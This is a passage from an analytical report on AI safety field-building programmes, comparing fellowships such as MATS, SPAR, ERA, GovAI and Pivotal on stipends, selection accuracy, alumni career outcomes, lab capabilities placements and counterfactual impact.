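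Ellen thinks the weakest camps were the third, when he was burned out, and the fourth, which had to move online at short notice. If he is right, the group that Arb tracked includes one of the worst camps, and its conversion rate may be lower than a typical camp's. If Habryka is right, the group comes entirely from the better years, and its rate is too high for the camps that donors are now being asked to support.

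The camp's best-funded project offers some evidence for both sides. It came from the eighth camp, which Habryka had advised against funding, and the project's backers included Open Philanthropy. A camp with mostly unpromising projects had evidently produced at least one that several funders wanted. But that also fits Habryka's view that a small fraction of the projects were worth supporting. A funder could have saved money by funding only those, if it could tell in advance which they were.

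Linsefors doubts that anyone can do this reliably. She expects most people to dislike most of the projects and to disagree about which are good. She also noted that the fund turned the camp down around the time money for AI safety became scarce. Chris Leong, who attended in 2020 and later returned as a lead, wanted the camp to be stricter, arguing that newcomers would learn more from projects with a strong case for their impact. Linsefors replied that the camp already required a sensible case. AI Safety Camp has since moved some way towards the critics, saying it will examine research assumptions more rigorously when it selects future projects.

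Austin Chen, who gave AI Safety Camp $1,000 on Manifund, was reluctant to give much more partly because he disliked its agenda of stopping or pausing the development of artificial general intelligence. Ellen, who believes that nobody can make such a system safe, selects the projects with this aim. The camp had about five of them in each of 2024 and 2025, and doubled the number to ten for 2026. Ellen replied that most projects are about safety research. He also gave his own reason not to donate, which was that some alumni had gone to work at OpenAI and DeepMind. Arb would have counted those alumni as successes if they had published a first paper.

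Donors who give AI Safety Camp at least $5,000 can now direct the money to one area, such as interpretability or campaigning for a pause. Two donors have given a total of $15,000 for the stop and pause projects. A funder who shares Habryka's doubts could use this option to support only the research it believes in.

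## How do research fellowships choose participants?

AI Safety Camp's organisers and critics disagree about whether anyone can recognise good projects in advance. Fellowships have to make a similar judgement about people, and they risk more money on each choice because most support a fellow full time for months.

### What fellows receive

For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS has raised its stipend to $19,200. It also gives each fellow $24,000 of computing, housing, food and travel. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, mentors work at frontier labs, non-profits, universities and government institutes, and they meet each fellow for at least an hour a week. MATS groups mentors into "streams" that share a research agenda. In one stream, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before saying which they want.

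An hour a week isn't much, so fellows also have a research manager, who comments on their plans and helps when a project stalls. At MATS, these managers can also coach fellows on careers and conference submissions.

About 75% of fellows stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Summer 2022*, a page that also gives the terms for autumn 2026, lists $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for computing. On these terms, a fellow who stays for six extra months receives about $137,000 in total, including the initial 12 weeks, so admitting someone is a much bigger commitment than funding those 12 weeks alone.

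Other fellowships offer similar support on different scales. *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026) describes a London programme with a mentor, a research manager and up to six months of extra funding. Pivotal's *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* also lists a computing budget. ERA, in Cambridge, takes fellows in technical safety and governance. GovAI, which works on AI governance, pays £12,000 for three months, according to After School Africa's *GovAI UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track (£12,000 Salary)*. SPAR is part-time and does not require research experience.

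| Programme | Format | Stipend | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, Berkeley or London | $19,200, plus housing | $24,000 |
| SPAR | 5–20 hours a week, remote | None | Not stated |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, London | £6,000–£8,000, plus £2,000 for housing | £2,500 or more |
| ERA | 10 weeks, Cambridge | £10,000 | Not stated |
| GovAI | 3 months, London | £12,000 | Not stated |
| Anthropic | 4 months, Berkeley, London or remote | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |
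| OpenAI | Nearly 5 months, Berkeley or remote | Monthly, amount not stated | Credits for its models |

The need for a visa excludes some able people from research fellowships before anyone reads their applications. Anthropic pays more than twice MATS's weekly stipend but does not sponsor visas, so its fellows must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS arranges visas for participants in Berkeley but not in London.

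### From application to offer

MATS applicants first fill in a general form, take a 20-minute reasoning test and name two referees. Those who want to do empirical research, which means running experiments on AI models, then take one or two tests of coding and research judgement. Applicants who do well apply to particular streams, whose mentors may interview them or set more work. Mentors rank the applicants, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to decide who gets an offer.

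The most detailed figures on this process come from an unsigned website, *MATS fellow selection* (dated 10 May 2026). It appears to use MATS's own records, since its summer 2026 cohort size matches MATS's official page and it describes internal forms and scores that an outsider would be unlikely to have. However, MATS does not seem to have confirmed publicly that the site is genuine. References to software bugs and "project memory" suggest that an AI agent did much of the work.

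The site's tables are a better guide than its prose, which sometimes contradicts them. For example, the text about the applicant pool describes a growing share of people with only a bachelor's degree, while the table next to it shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, another part of the site, gives these figures for summer 2026:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
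|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream considered them further | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The last figure fits MATS's own statement that it takes about 4–7% of applicants.

According to the site, an AI model did much of the early sorting, screening out applicants who clearly fell short and grading the rest. For empirical applicants, research skill counted for 50% of the score, technical skill for 35% and soft skills for 15%. The model gave applicants less credit for research experience far from their chosen streams. MATS may disqualify applicants who use AI to write their answers, except where a test allows it.

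ERA chooses fellows before finding them mentors. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, applicants spend about two hours on short essays, and ERA interviews roughly the top 20%. The strongest then have a second interview while ERA contacts their referees. Applicants don't need to match a particular mentor's project, but they accept a place before knowing who will supervise them.

GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes a first round with a written application and a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning. The listings site Opportunity Desk (2026) describes the later rounds for GovAI's summer fellowship as a paid work test followed by an interview, both remote.

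At SPAR, mentors choose their own participants, so the odds depend heavily on the project. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports that in autumn 2025 the most popular project had 249 applicants and the least popular had five. Of people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The 33% is lower than it would be if each application had an independent chance of success. In that case, the 13% rate would imply about a 9% chance per application, and someone who sent eight would have slightly better than even odds of getting a place. Either mentors tend to turn down the same people, or applicants take less care when they apply to many projects.

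Competition for SPAR has increased sharply. One participant put the acceptance rate for autumn 2025 at around 18%. In 2026, Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people from 6,000 applications, or somewhat more than 8%. Kairos thinks many of the additional applications are weaker, so a strong applicant's chances have probably fallen by less than the overall acceptance rate. Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of applicants.

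### What applying costs

A student who blogs as yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS. The general form took four hours, questions from individual streams took 13, a coding test took two and a work test took three. The stream questions take so long because many mentors write their own. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a 2024 round in which ten of the 18 mentors in one part of the form set questions, some requiring answers of several hundred words.

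One applicant, yeedrag, spent about 60 hours applying to seven programmes and received offers from SPAR, ERA and Constellation's Astra fellowship. MATS turned yeedrag down, although by yeedrag's understanding it makes offers to 5–8% of applicants and ERA to only about 1%.

If the applicants who reached the MATS mentors in summer 2026 each spent 22 hours applying and the rest each spent two, they spent about 20,000 hours in total for 126 offers. That is about four weeks of full-time work per offer, most of it done by people who did not get one.

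Pivotal argues that a low acceptance rate shouldn't put people off if their interests and background are a plausible fit, and it offers a calculator to help them decide. The reasoning is that applying is worthwhile when:

*Chance of a place × gain from having it > hours spent × value of an hour*

Suppose someone values their time at £20 an hour, needs four hours to apply and has a 3% chance of getting a place. The application costs them £80, so it is worthwhile if the place would be worth at least £2,700 more to them than their alternative. A student with no summer plans would get more than that from Pivotal's stipend alone. If the application took 22 hours, the place would have to be worth about £14,700 more, and applying would not be worthwhile for many people. Pivotal has acted on this by cutting its main form to under an hour for most people, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor.

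The argument is sound for applicants who know their chances, but few do. An average chance of 3% probably combines a few people with excellent chances and a majority with almost none. Pivotal also benefits from a larger pool while applicants do most of the extra work, and it pays $1,000 to anyone who recommends a person it accepts. An extra applicant doesn't create an extra place, so the field gains only if that person would do better than whoever they displace. GovAI's paid work test is fairer because GovAI pays applicants for some of the extra work it asks them to do.

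### Does selection find the best people?

Another part of the unsigned site, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, compares information from fellows' applications, such as education and coding scores, with the ratings their mentors later gave them. It covers the three MATS cohorts before summer 2026. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* examines the coding test separately.

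| Cohort | Variation in ratings explained by application features | How often an admitted applicant had a higher coding score than a rejected one | Correlation between coding scores and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8% | 71% | −0.11 |
| 8 | 34% | 70% | −0.18 |
| 9 | 26% | 78% | +0.02 |

If the features explained 100% of the variation, MATS could have predicted every rating from the applications. According to the site's text, they explained less than 25% in every cohort, but the table contradicts this for two of the three. The table's figures are probably too high, though. The calculation for cohorts 8 and 9 used at least seven features to fit the ratings of only 67 and 55 people, and seven random features would have explained 11–13% of the variation by chance. Correcting for this lowers the figures for those cohorts to about 26% and 15%. A quarter of the variation is therefore a reasonable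 upper estimate of how much MATS could predict about its fellows' ratings.

Explaining a quarter of the variation means a correlation of 0.5, because 0.5² is 0.25. That would be a respectable result for most selection methods, but it leaves room for many mistakes. Suppose 2,000 people apply, a programme admits the 100 with the best applications, and application quality has a correlation of 0.5 with how well people would do as fellows. If both follow a bell curve, a person must be at least 1.645 standard deviations above average to be in the top 5% on either measure. About 1.2% of applicants, or 24 people, would be that far above average on both.

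So the programme admits 24 of the 100 people who would have done best and rejects the other 76. Choosing at random would admit five of them. The fellows' average performance would still beat that of about 85% of applicants, although around 12 fellows would do worse than the average applicant. Even if better selection raised the correlation to 0.7, the programme would reject 61 of the best 100. If a few exceptional people account for most of a fellowship's value, as Kairos assumes, these rejections could lose much of that value.

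The real correlation across all applicants may be higher than the ratings suggest, because MATS has ratings only for people it admitted. Nearly all of them had good applications, so the differences between their applications are small. Their performance still varies for all the usual reasons, such as how well the project suits them. Small differences in applications can't explain much of that variation, even if the large differences between fellows and rejected applicants would have mattered a great deal. Statisticians call this range restriction, and if a programme selects purely on application scores, its size is:

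*Correlation among fellows = ρu ÷ √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)*

Here ρ is the correlation among all applicants, and u is the spread of application scores among fellows divided by the spread among all applicants. When a programme admits the top 5%, u is about 0.37. A correlation of 0.5 among all applicants would then shrink to 0.21 among fellows, and application scores would seem to explain 4% of the variation instead of 25%.

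A correlation of 0.5 among fellows would imply about 0.84 among all applicants. The true figure is probably lower, because 0.84 is implausibly high for any application form and MATS does not select purely on these features. Even at 0.84, the programme would reject about 45 of the best 100 applicants, so a fellowship that admits 5% of applicants almost certainly turns away a large share of the best ones.

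The site's data include a similar effect. Among all empirical applicants, those a stream later ranked had higher application review scores than those no stream ranked in 82% of pairwise comparisons. Among applicants who had already reached the mentors, this fell to 68%. The 82% figure is partly circular, since applicants with low scores rarely reached a mentor who could rank them. The same score correlated at only 0.05 with results on a five-hour engineering test run by researchers outside MATS, but the 87 people who completed that test had all passed earlier rounds.

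Range restriction also weakens the site's recommendation to drop the coding test or rely on it less. The test influenced admission, so someone who got in with a poor score probably had another strength, such as a serious interest in safety. Among fellows, higher coding scores went with lower ratings for commitment to the mission in all three cohorts. The test might therefore separate strong applicants from weak ones even if its scores are unrelated to ratings among those admitted. In summer 2026, MATS apparently sent 14 people to the mentors by a special route based on their coding scores, and streams ranked five of them. Streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had got through in the normal way. The numbers are tiny and being ranked is different from doing good research, but this result is a reason to keep the test until there is better evidence.

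The mentors' ratings are also unreliable. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation in those scores. A mentor who likes a fellow's research probably rates them higher on everything else. This makes the ratings harder to predict, so applications again look less useful than they are.

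Programmes learn far more about fellows from watching them work for three months than from their applications, but they make little use of this when deciding who stays. MATS bases extensions on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's work, and accepts about 80% of those who apply. If 75% of all fellows continue, about 94% must have applied, so weak fellows are not leaving of their own accord. Pivotal accepted about 90% in its latest cohort. Nearly all of these fellows may deserve more funding, but if applications are such poor predictors, a programme might do better to admit more people for a short trial and then be much stricter about extensions. The trial would require more mentors, and some people would have to leave a job for a few weeks of work with no guarantee of an extension.

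### What happens to rejected applicants

In summer 2026, 678 applicants reached the MATS mentors but did not initially receive an offer, including 63 on the waiting list. Many had already done hours of tests and written detailed answers. MATS encourages people to reapply, and about a quarter of that cohort's applicants had applied before. At least one stream ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants, mostly because returning applicants were more likely to pass the early rounds. Reapplying seems to help, though people who came close the first time are also more likely to try again.

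Applying to several programmes partly makes up for inaccurate selection. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, an applicant among the best 5% has a 24% chance of getting in. If three programmes judged that person independently, the chance of at least one acceptance would be about 56%. In practice, the programmes read much the same CV and contact the same referees, so they will make some of the same mistakes.

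SPAR tells rejected applicants that the gap between acceptance and rejection can be small and that other mentors may want different skills. It suggests that technical applicants replicate a published paper and that policy applicants build up writing samples. This advice is useful for beginners, but someone who narrowly missed a place may learn more from being told how close they came.

Programmes also make simple administrative mistakes. SPAR initially rejected yeedrag from every project, although two mentors had wanted to take the student on. The mentors contacted yeedrag personally and were surprised by the rejection. After speaking to Kairos, yeedrag got a place. Another programme revealed the identities of everyone it had rejected in the same round.

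Through its Talent Commons database, Kairos hopes to make better use of what programmes learn about people. It is testing the database with several field-building organisations in the United States and plans to expand it soon. Kairos describes it as "consent-first". People will be able to see everything on their profile, add to it and opt out at any time. The database could eventually support a single application for several programmes, which would save applicants a lot of time. Astra already accepts the coding scores and references that people submit to MATS.

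A programme with 20 places and 50 good applicants could use the database to recommend the other 30 elsewhere. But programmes could also share their mistakes. If three fellowships all relied on the first one's decision, the strong applicant in the example would again have a 24% chance instead of 56%. Kairos could reduce this risk by letting programmes share recommendations and completed work but not rejections or low scores. The right to opt out may also become less useful if the database succeeds, because employers who search it first will not find people who have left.

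## Where do fellows work afterwards?

Most fellows seem to stay in AI safety after their fellowship. Published estimates of the share who do mostly lie between 60% and 90%. Programmes differ in how they track former fellows and in what they count as AI safety work, so these figures are not suitable for ranking the fellowships.

### What MATS found

In early and mid-2024, MATS ran the first detailed survey of this kind. It wrote to the alumni of its first four programmes, the last of which took place in summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, meaning research on giving AI systems the goals their developers intend and on limiting the damage if that fails. Another 29% were doing alignment research without an employer. MATS combined the two groups and reported that 78% were doing alignment work.

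Many respondents were still looking for a settled job. Since MATS, 54% had got past the first round of interviews for at least one position, and of those in this group who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. If those who gave no details did equally well, about a third of all respondents had taken a new job. When MATS asked what help they needed, 39% wanted job recommendations and 46% wanted introductions to research collaborators.

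A bigger problem is that more than half of the alumni did not reply. The true share depends on what those people were doing:

*Share of all alumni in the field = 0.46 × 78% + 0.54 × share of non-respondents in the field*

If none of the non-respondents worked in the field, the true figure was about 36%. If all of them did, it was about 90%. If they were half as likely as the respondents to work in the field, it was 57%. People who have left AI safety have less reason to answer a survey from an AI safety programme, so the true figure was probably somewhat below 78%, though people busy with new safety jobs may also not respond.

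MATS knew the survey was incomplete. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at frontier labs, MATS replied that it was looking up where each person had ended up, since most of this information is public. In 2026, it reported that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. These figures probably come from that search.

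The 80% is surprisingly high if it covers everyone. For 80% of the people in the 2024 survey's four programmes to be in the field, 82% of non-respondents would have to be in it, slightly more than the share of respondents who were. That could be true now even if it wasn't in 2024, because people have had two more years to find jobs in a growing field. Later cohorts may also have done better than the first four. And "safety or security" is a broader category than "alignment or control", which seems to leave out policy work.

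In an earlier announcement, MATS said that the 80% included more than 200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood and other organisations. MATS had trained about 450 people by then, including its 2025 cohorts, so the 80% amounted to at most 360 people, and at least 55% of them worked for an organisation rather than independently.

By the same figures, between 25 and 45 alumni became founders. Several may have founded the same organisation, so there could be far fewer organisations than founders. MATS says they founded active start-ups, but Kidd, who helps run the programme, has described the same 10% as founders of "orgs or teams", which could include someone who started a team inside an existing organisation. Even so, the founders may be the most important result MATS has reported. A new organisation employs other people, and if a few alumni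 account for most of the value, as Kairos assumes, some of those few are likely to be founders.

### Five months after an extension

A smaller study gives a better idea of the first months after the programme. After the main programme in early 2024, 50 fellows applied for a four-month extension and 36 got one, mostly by getting a mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a good review of their research plan. About five months after the extension ended, MATS interviewed or surveyed 18 of the 36. It reported that 11 (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work and three (17%) had no job.

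MATS saw unemployment among its alumni as a partial failure to prepare them for life after the programme. It thought some had no backup plan and some still lacked technical skill or research experience. It proposed offering career coaching throughout the extension and identifying people at risk early, such as those who would need a visa.

In an earlier survey, at the end of the extension, nearly all the fellows who responded hoped to join an existing safety organisation. Few ended up doing what they had planned. Two started or continued a PhD as intended, one co-founded Decode Research, and one was hired by a safety organisation. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier lab and did so.

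MATS had selected these extension fellows twice, but the results come from late 2024, and labs have hired many more people since. Anthropic alone has hired over a third of its 200 or more fellows, or roughly 70 people. The study is therefore a poor guide to a current fellow's chances of getting a job at a lab. It is still a useful warning that a published paper may not lead to a job, since about 75% of the extension fellows had published their results in some form.

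### Other fellowships

Outside MATS, the clearest figure comes from GovAI, whose fellows mostly study AI policy. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about 60% of former fellows hold a longer-term job in AI governance one year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields.

GovAI's figure is lower than 80%, but its definition is much stricter. It excludes former fellows who are on six-month government placements or have moved into technical AI safety. Under MATS's definition, GovAI would probably report a considerably higher figure. A shortage of able applicants is also unlikely to explain the difference, since GovAI received about 9,700 applications in 2024 and took roughly 36 fellows.

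LASR Labs, a research programme in London, has claimed that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, which prepares people for AI policy careers in Europe, has reported 70%, or 58 of its 83 alumni. The audit of 17 programmes described earlier found LASR's figure only in recruitment posts and Talos's only in an appeal for donations. LASR doesn't give the counts behind its percentage, and its wording could also include people who took a safety job and then left the field, whereas MATS counts what its alumni do now.

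Counting how many participants have jobs at the end of a programme can make offers they received beforehand look like the programme's successes. At the end of the eighth round of ARENA, the machine learning engineering course, six participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but ARENA disclosed that all six had received their offers before the course began. Six other participants were being considered for at least one job.

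Kairos counted about 80 people in full-time jobs by searching online instead of running a survey, so non-response doesn't affect the count. But the search probably missed people with little information about themselves online, and Kairos included only employers that met what it calls "a relatively high bar" for commitment to safety. The count is therefore a minimum, and it can't be compared with the percentages above without the number of participants.

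Alumni surveys are cheap to run but can be unreliable. The unsigned website on MATS's selection describes one from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 replies, and warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to respond. The site's table implies that about 95% of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, but the text below it says 50% to more than 80%. Neither figure is reliable. ML4Good has taken a better approach by publishing its response rate and trying to estimate outcomes for people who did not reply.

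### Moving from one fellowship to another

The broadest dataset comes from outside the programmes. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reports reviewing 647 profiles of participants in nine fellowships. He chose programmes he thought could lead directly to a job. They include research fellowships such as MATS and GovAI, as well as Talos and Tarbell, which focus on placing people in jobs.

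Clay found that 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 afterwards, so 13 must have done both.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did any other fellowship | Did one before | Did one afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
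| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| **All** | **647** | **21.5%** | **12.4%** | **11.1%** |

The rows add up to 665, presumably because some people belong to two of the nine programmes. ERA and Talos fellows were nearly twice as likely as average to do another fellowship afterwards, but both groups are so small that the true rate for either could be anywhere from just over 10% to about 30%. Among the larger groups, MATS fellows were the least likely to do another fellowship. Clay concluded that ERA may be an earlier step than its reputation suggests, with people often moving on to something else. He counted 13 direct links between ERA and GovAI, as many as between SPAR and MATS.

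The real rates are probably higher. Clay could include only people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and he thinks people often leave out less competitive programmes. Some of the 647 were also still in their fellowship, so they had not yet had a chance to do another. The omissions on LinkedIn also weaken his conclusion that fellowships mostly take people from outside the usual sequence of programmes, because a MATS fellow who first did SPAR may not have listed it.

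Clay thought it inefficient for more than a tenth of fellows to go on to another programme at the same level. A commenter disagreed, comparing a fellowship to funding and mentoring for a career change, which takes some people three months and others six. Both could be right. A fellow who uses ERA to find a subject and MATS to write a good paper has spent the time well, but one who does a second fellowship because nobody offered them a job may be no closer to getting one at the end.

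At current rates, a person who does ERA and then MATS gets a £10,000 stipend from ERA and $43,200 in stipend and computing from MATS. An estimate of the cost of that person's eventual job should include both amounts. Both programmes can also report the job as a success. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was doing a project at AI Safety Camp and had recently finished another organisation's introductory fellowship, so that person could appear in three sets of results.

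Clay also estimated that around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, mostly at non-profits. He warned that this was only a rough indication. He produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract information from the profiles and his own judgement to decide who counted as working in AI safety. When a commenter was surprised that the figure was so high, he replied that he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

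He cited a similar finding from MATS as support. But about a third of the profiles belong to MATS alumni, so the two results are partly about the same people, and the second 80% should not be treated as confirmation of the first. His sample probably also leans towards people who stayed in the field, since those who moved to an unrelated career have less reason to keep an AI safety fellowship on their profile.

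### What counts as AI safety work?

These figures differ partly because the programmes define success differently.

| Source | People covered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 of about 157 | Alignment or control work, including internships and independent research | 78% |
| MATS, extension follow-up | 18 of 36 | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% |
| MATS, 2026 | Alumni from before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security | 80% |
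| GovAI | Alumni a year later | A longer-term role in AI governance | About 60% |
| Talos | 83 alumni | Not stated | 70% |
| LASR Labs | Not stated | "Gone on to work" in AI safety or security | 90% |
| Clay | 647 profiles from nine fellowships | Clay's own judgement | About 80% |
| Kairos | Not stated | A full-time job at an employer it considers committed to safety | About 80 people |

The definition can matter more than anything the programme did. In the extension follow-up, six of the 18 fellows were doing independent research, four were taking PhDs and one worked at a technical safety organisation. Depending on which of them count, the same 18 people produce very different success rates:

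| What counts as success | Fellows | Share of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| A job at a technical safety organisation | 1 | 6% |
| That or independent research | 7 | 39% |
| Either of those or a PhD | 11 | 61% |
| Any safety-related work at all | 15 | 83% |

The figure in the first row may be too low, because MATS elsewhere reports that about 17%, or three people, were at established organisations. The figure in the third row matches the 61% that MATS described as working full time on AI safety, although MATS does not say whether they are the same 11 people.

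The 78% figure from the 2024 survey depends most on whether independent research counts. Without it, the figure falls to 49%. If none of the non-respondents were in the field, 22% of all alumni had an alignment job or internship. Excluding independent researchers altogether would be too harsh, because some of the most useful alumni began that way, and the survey's respondents included founders of Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval, all new AI safety organisations.

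But people often do independent research while they wait for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". Independent research also costs donors more than a job at a university or company does. Fellows who wanted the 2024 extension generally got their funding from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, which also paid for MATS. By Arb's reasoning, a funder that pays for both a fellow's training and their later salary gains much less than it would if someone else paid the salary.

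Academics are harder to classify. One MATS alumnus had gone back to Imperial College to turn an idea from the programme into a doctoral project, which is clearly AI safety work. Another was doing postdoctoral research on unrelated topics and thinking about alignment in their spare time. A programme that counted every academic with an interest in safety would include both. GovAI excludes all graduate students from its 60%, even those whose doctorates are about AI governance.

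A second fellowship is the weakest of these outcomes. It shows that someone is still interested and that another programme accepted them, but it is more training, and no employer has yet decided to pay for their work. If all 72 people who did another fellowship in Clay's data were still in it, and he had counted them all as working in AI safety, the share with a more lasting position would be about 69% instead of 80%. The true effect is certainly smaller, since many of them have moved on. For the same reason, MATS is right to restrict its figure to people who graduated before 2025, because most fellows now stay for an extension, during which MATS itself supports them. In an announcement for its summer 2026 programme, MATS dropped this restriction and applied the 80% to its alumni in general.

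The programmes also disagree about whether to judge the job or the employer. MATS asked people what they worked on, so a safety researcher counts wherever they are employed. Kairos looks first at the employer, so it would count a bookkeeper at a small safety non-profit and might exclude a good interpretability researcher at a company it doesn't trust. It makes more sense to judge researchers by their work, but judging the employer makes sense for operations staff, whose work matters only because of what their colleagues do.

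No single definition will suit every donor, so programmes could report each group separately: jobs at non-profits, in government and on lab safety teams, other jobs at labs, doctorates on safety, independent research, further fellowships and everything else. GovAI has just built its first full database of alumni careers, so it could publish such a breakdown fairly easily. MATS presumably has much of the same information about its own alumni.

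### Do fellowships supply the companies building dangerous AI?

Some critics see a job at a frontier lab as a harmful outcome, even when a programme counts it as a success. They argue that a fellow who joins Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI strengthens a company trying to build more powerful AI. Remmelt Ellen, who helps run AI Safety Camp, gave this as his reason for not donating to it.

Few fellows seem to go straight into capabilities work. In its report on the 2024 survey, MATS first said that five of the 72 respondents (7%) worked on AI capabilities, but it later corrected this to one (1.4%). Two of the five had not completed the programme during the period covered, and another two had replied only in September 2024, after MATS had gathered the data for its statistics. Including the two late respondents would make it three out of 74 (4.1%), but MATS considered that misleading because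 it had left out other alumni who replied equally late.

The correction is reasonable, but one person is too few to estimate a rate. If we treat the 72 as a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7.5%, so the original 7% is still possible. The sample was also not random, and someone who has left safety research to make AI more powerful might well prefer not to tell MATS.

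MATS also published how the three described their jobs. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage when a model gains most of its general ability by learning from vast amounts of text. This is clearly capabilities work. The third worked at a start-up incubator and described the work as "AI safety-boosting startups", which many people would count as safety.

Clay's estimate is higher. Asked how many fellows work for the companies creating the risks, Clay replied that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, were at frontier labs in roles not explicitly on a safety team. Some of them may work in security or policy, so 4.5% probably overstates the share of fellows doing capabilities work at those labs. But it leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company.

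The highest estimate of the share of MATS alumni working in capabilities follows from a remark by the commenter who called MATS's participants "our alumni", that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80% are in safety, then about 10% are in capabilities, seven times the corrected 2024 figure of 1.4%. The commenter may have used different categories, more alumni may have moved into capabilities as labs have grown, or MATS may have looked up people who would not have answered a survey. Whatever the reason, 1.4% is probably too low now.

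### Is the trade worth it?

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) expected that most fellows would have worked in AI even without the programme, because most were already graduate students in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. This defence of MATS doesn't depend on only a tiny number of fellows going on to work in AI. MATS also tried to put off people who mainly wanted an AI career by paying much less than an industry internship and asking applicants difficult questions about AI safety.

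Kidd estimated that one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers, partly because safety had more easy problems left to solve and partly because most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". Kidd thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce five capabilities researchers, and that if it did, they would cancel out the work of at most one safety researcher.

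MATS has eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, so by Kidd's weights it loses only 1% to 3% of its benefit through alumni who work on capabilities. A similar split would also improve the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers. In the invented example from earlier, with 10,000 people working on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that added ten to capabilities and 80 to safety would lower the ratio from 10:1 to about 9.3:1.

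Kidd's weights describe a "typical" worker, but the two alumni on pretraining at Anthropic were not typical. They were helping to build some of the most capable models in the world rather than image generators, and a selective fellowship is likely to produce people who are good at that work. Someone who believes that faster progress at the frontier is the main danger could think one such person does enough harm to cancel the good done by eight ordinary safety researchers, which would eliminate MATS's benefit. That seems too pessimistic about most individual researchers, since each is a small part of a large team, but Kidd's weights can't be used to rule it out.

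Many more people take safety jobs at the labs, but the published figures don't list them separately. MATS confirmed that alumni on lab safety teams generally described themselves as working on alignment or control, so they count towards the 78%. One respondent said they were about to pause a PhD to join an Anthropic alignment team because the work could inform safety policies at Anthropic and elsewhere, and because the job would provide savings and engineering experience at a frontier lab. These are good reasons to take the job, but the engineering experience would be just as useful for capabilities work later.

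A safety team may also help its employer build and sell more powerful models. Training from human feedback is the standard example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it also made chatbots much more useful to paying customers. People in the field still disagree about whether the technique has been good for safety. A respected safety team can also make a company more attractive to recruits and more reassuring to governments.

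Someone who thinks these effects outweigh the benefits would advise fellows not to join a frontier lab, even its safety team, and would want programmes to stop counting some of the placements they now advertise. Outsiders can't tell how many of MATS's placements this would remove, because its list of more than 200 people combines labs with non-profits and a government institute. If 50 of those people were on lab safety teams, removing them would lower the 80% to between 60% and 69%.

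The case for joining a lab is that some safety work is much easier to do from inside. Lab researchers can study models before release and object when the company is about to take a risk. If everyone who cared about safety left, the labs would still build the models, with fewer people to study them or object. This argument is strongest for someone who will work directly on the safety of frontier models and is willing to resign if the company ignores the results. It is much weaker for someone who takes any available job at a lab in the hope of moving to the safety team later.

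Fellowships have some influence over where fellows work afterwards, since they choose the mentors and introduce fellows to employers. Anthropic and OpenAI now run fellowships, and Anthropic is the most likely employer for its own fellows. Independent programmes can more easily give fellows a real choice by including mentors from governments, universities and non-profits, and by discussing the arguments against working at a lab before anyone receives an offer.

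## How much would have happened without the programmes?

A programme can place nearly everyone it admits and still change very little if it chose people who would have entered the field anyway. As an invented example, suppose a selective fellowship places 80% of its participants in AI safety, but 70% of all participants would have entered the field without it. An introductory course places 20%, but 5% would have entered otherwise.

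| For every 100 participants | Selective fellowship | Introductory course |
|---|---|---|
| Work in AI safety afterwards | 80 | 20 |
| Would have done so anyway | 70 | 5 |
| **Added by the programme** | **10** | **15** |
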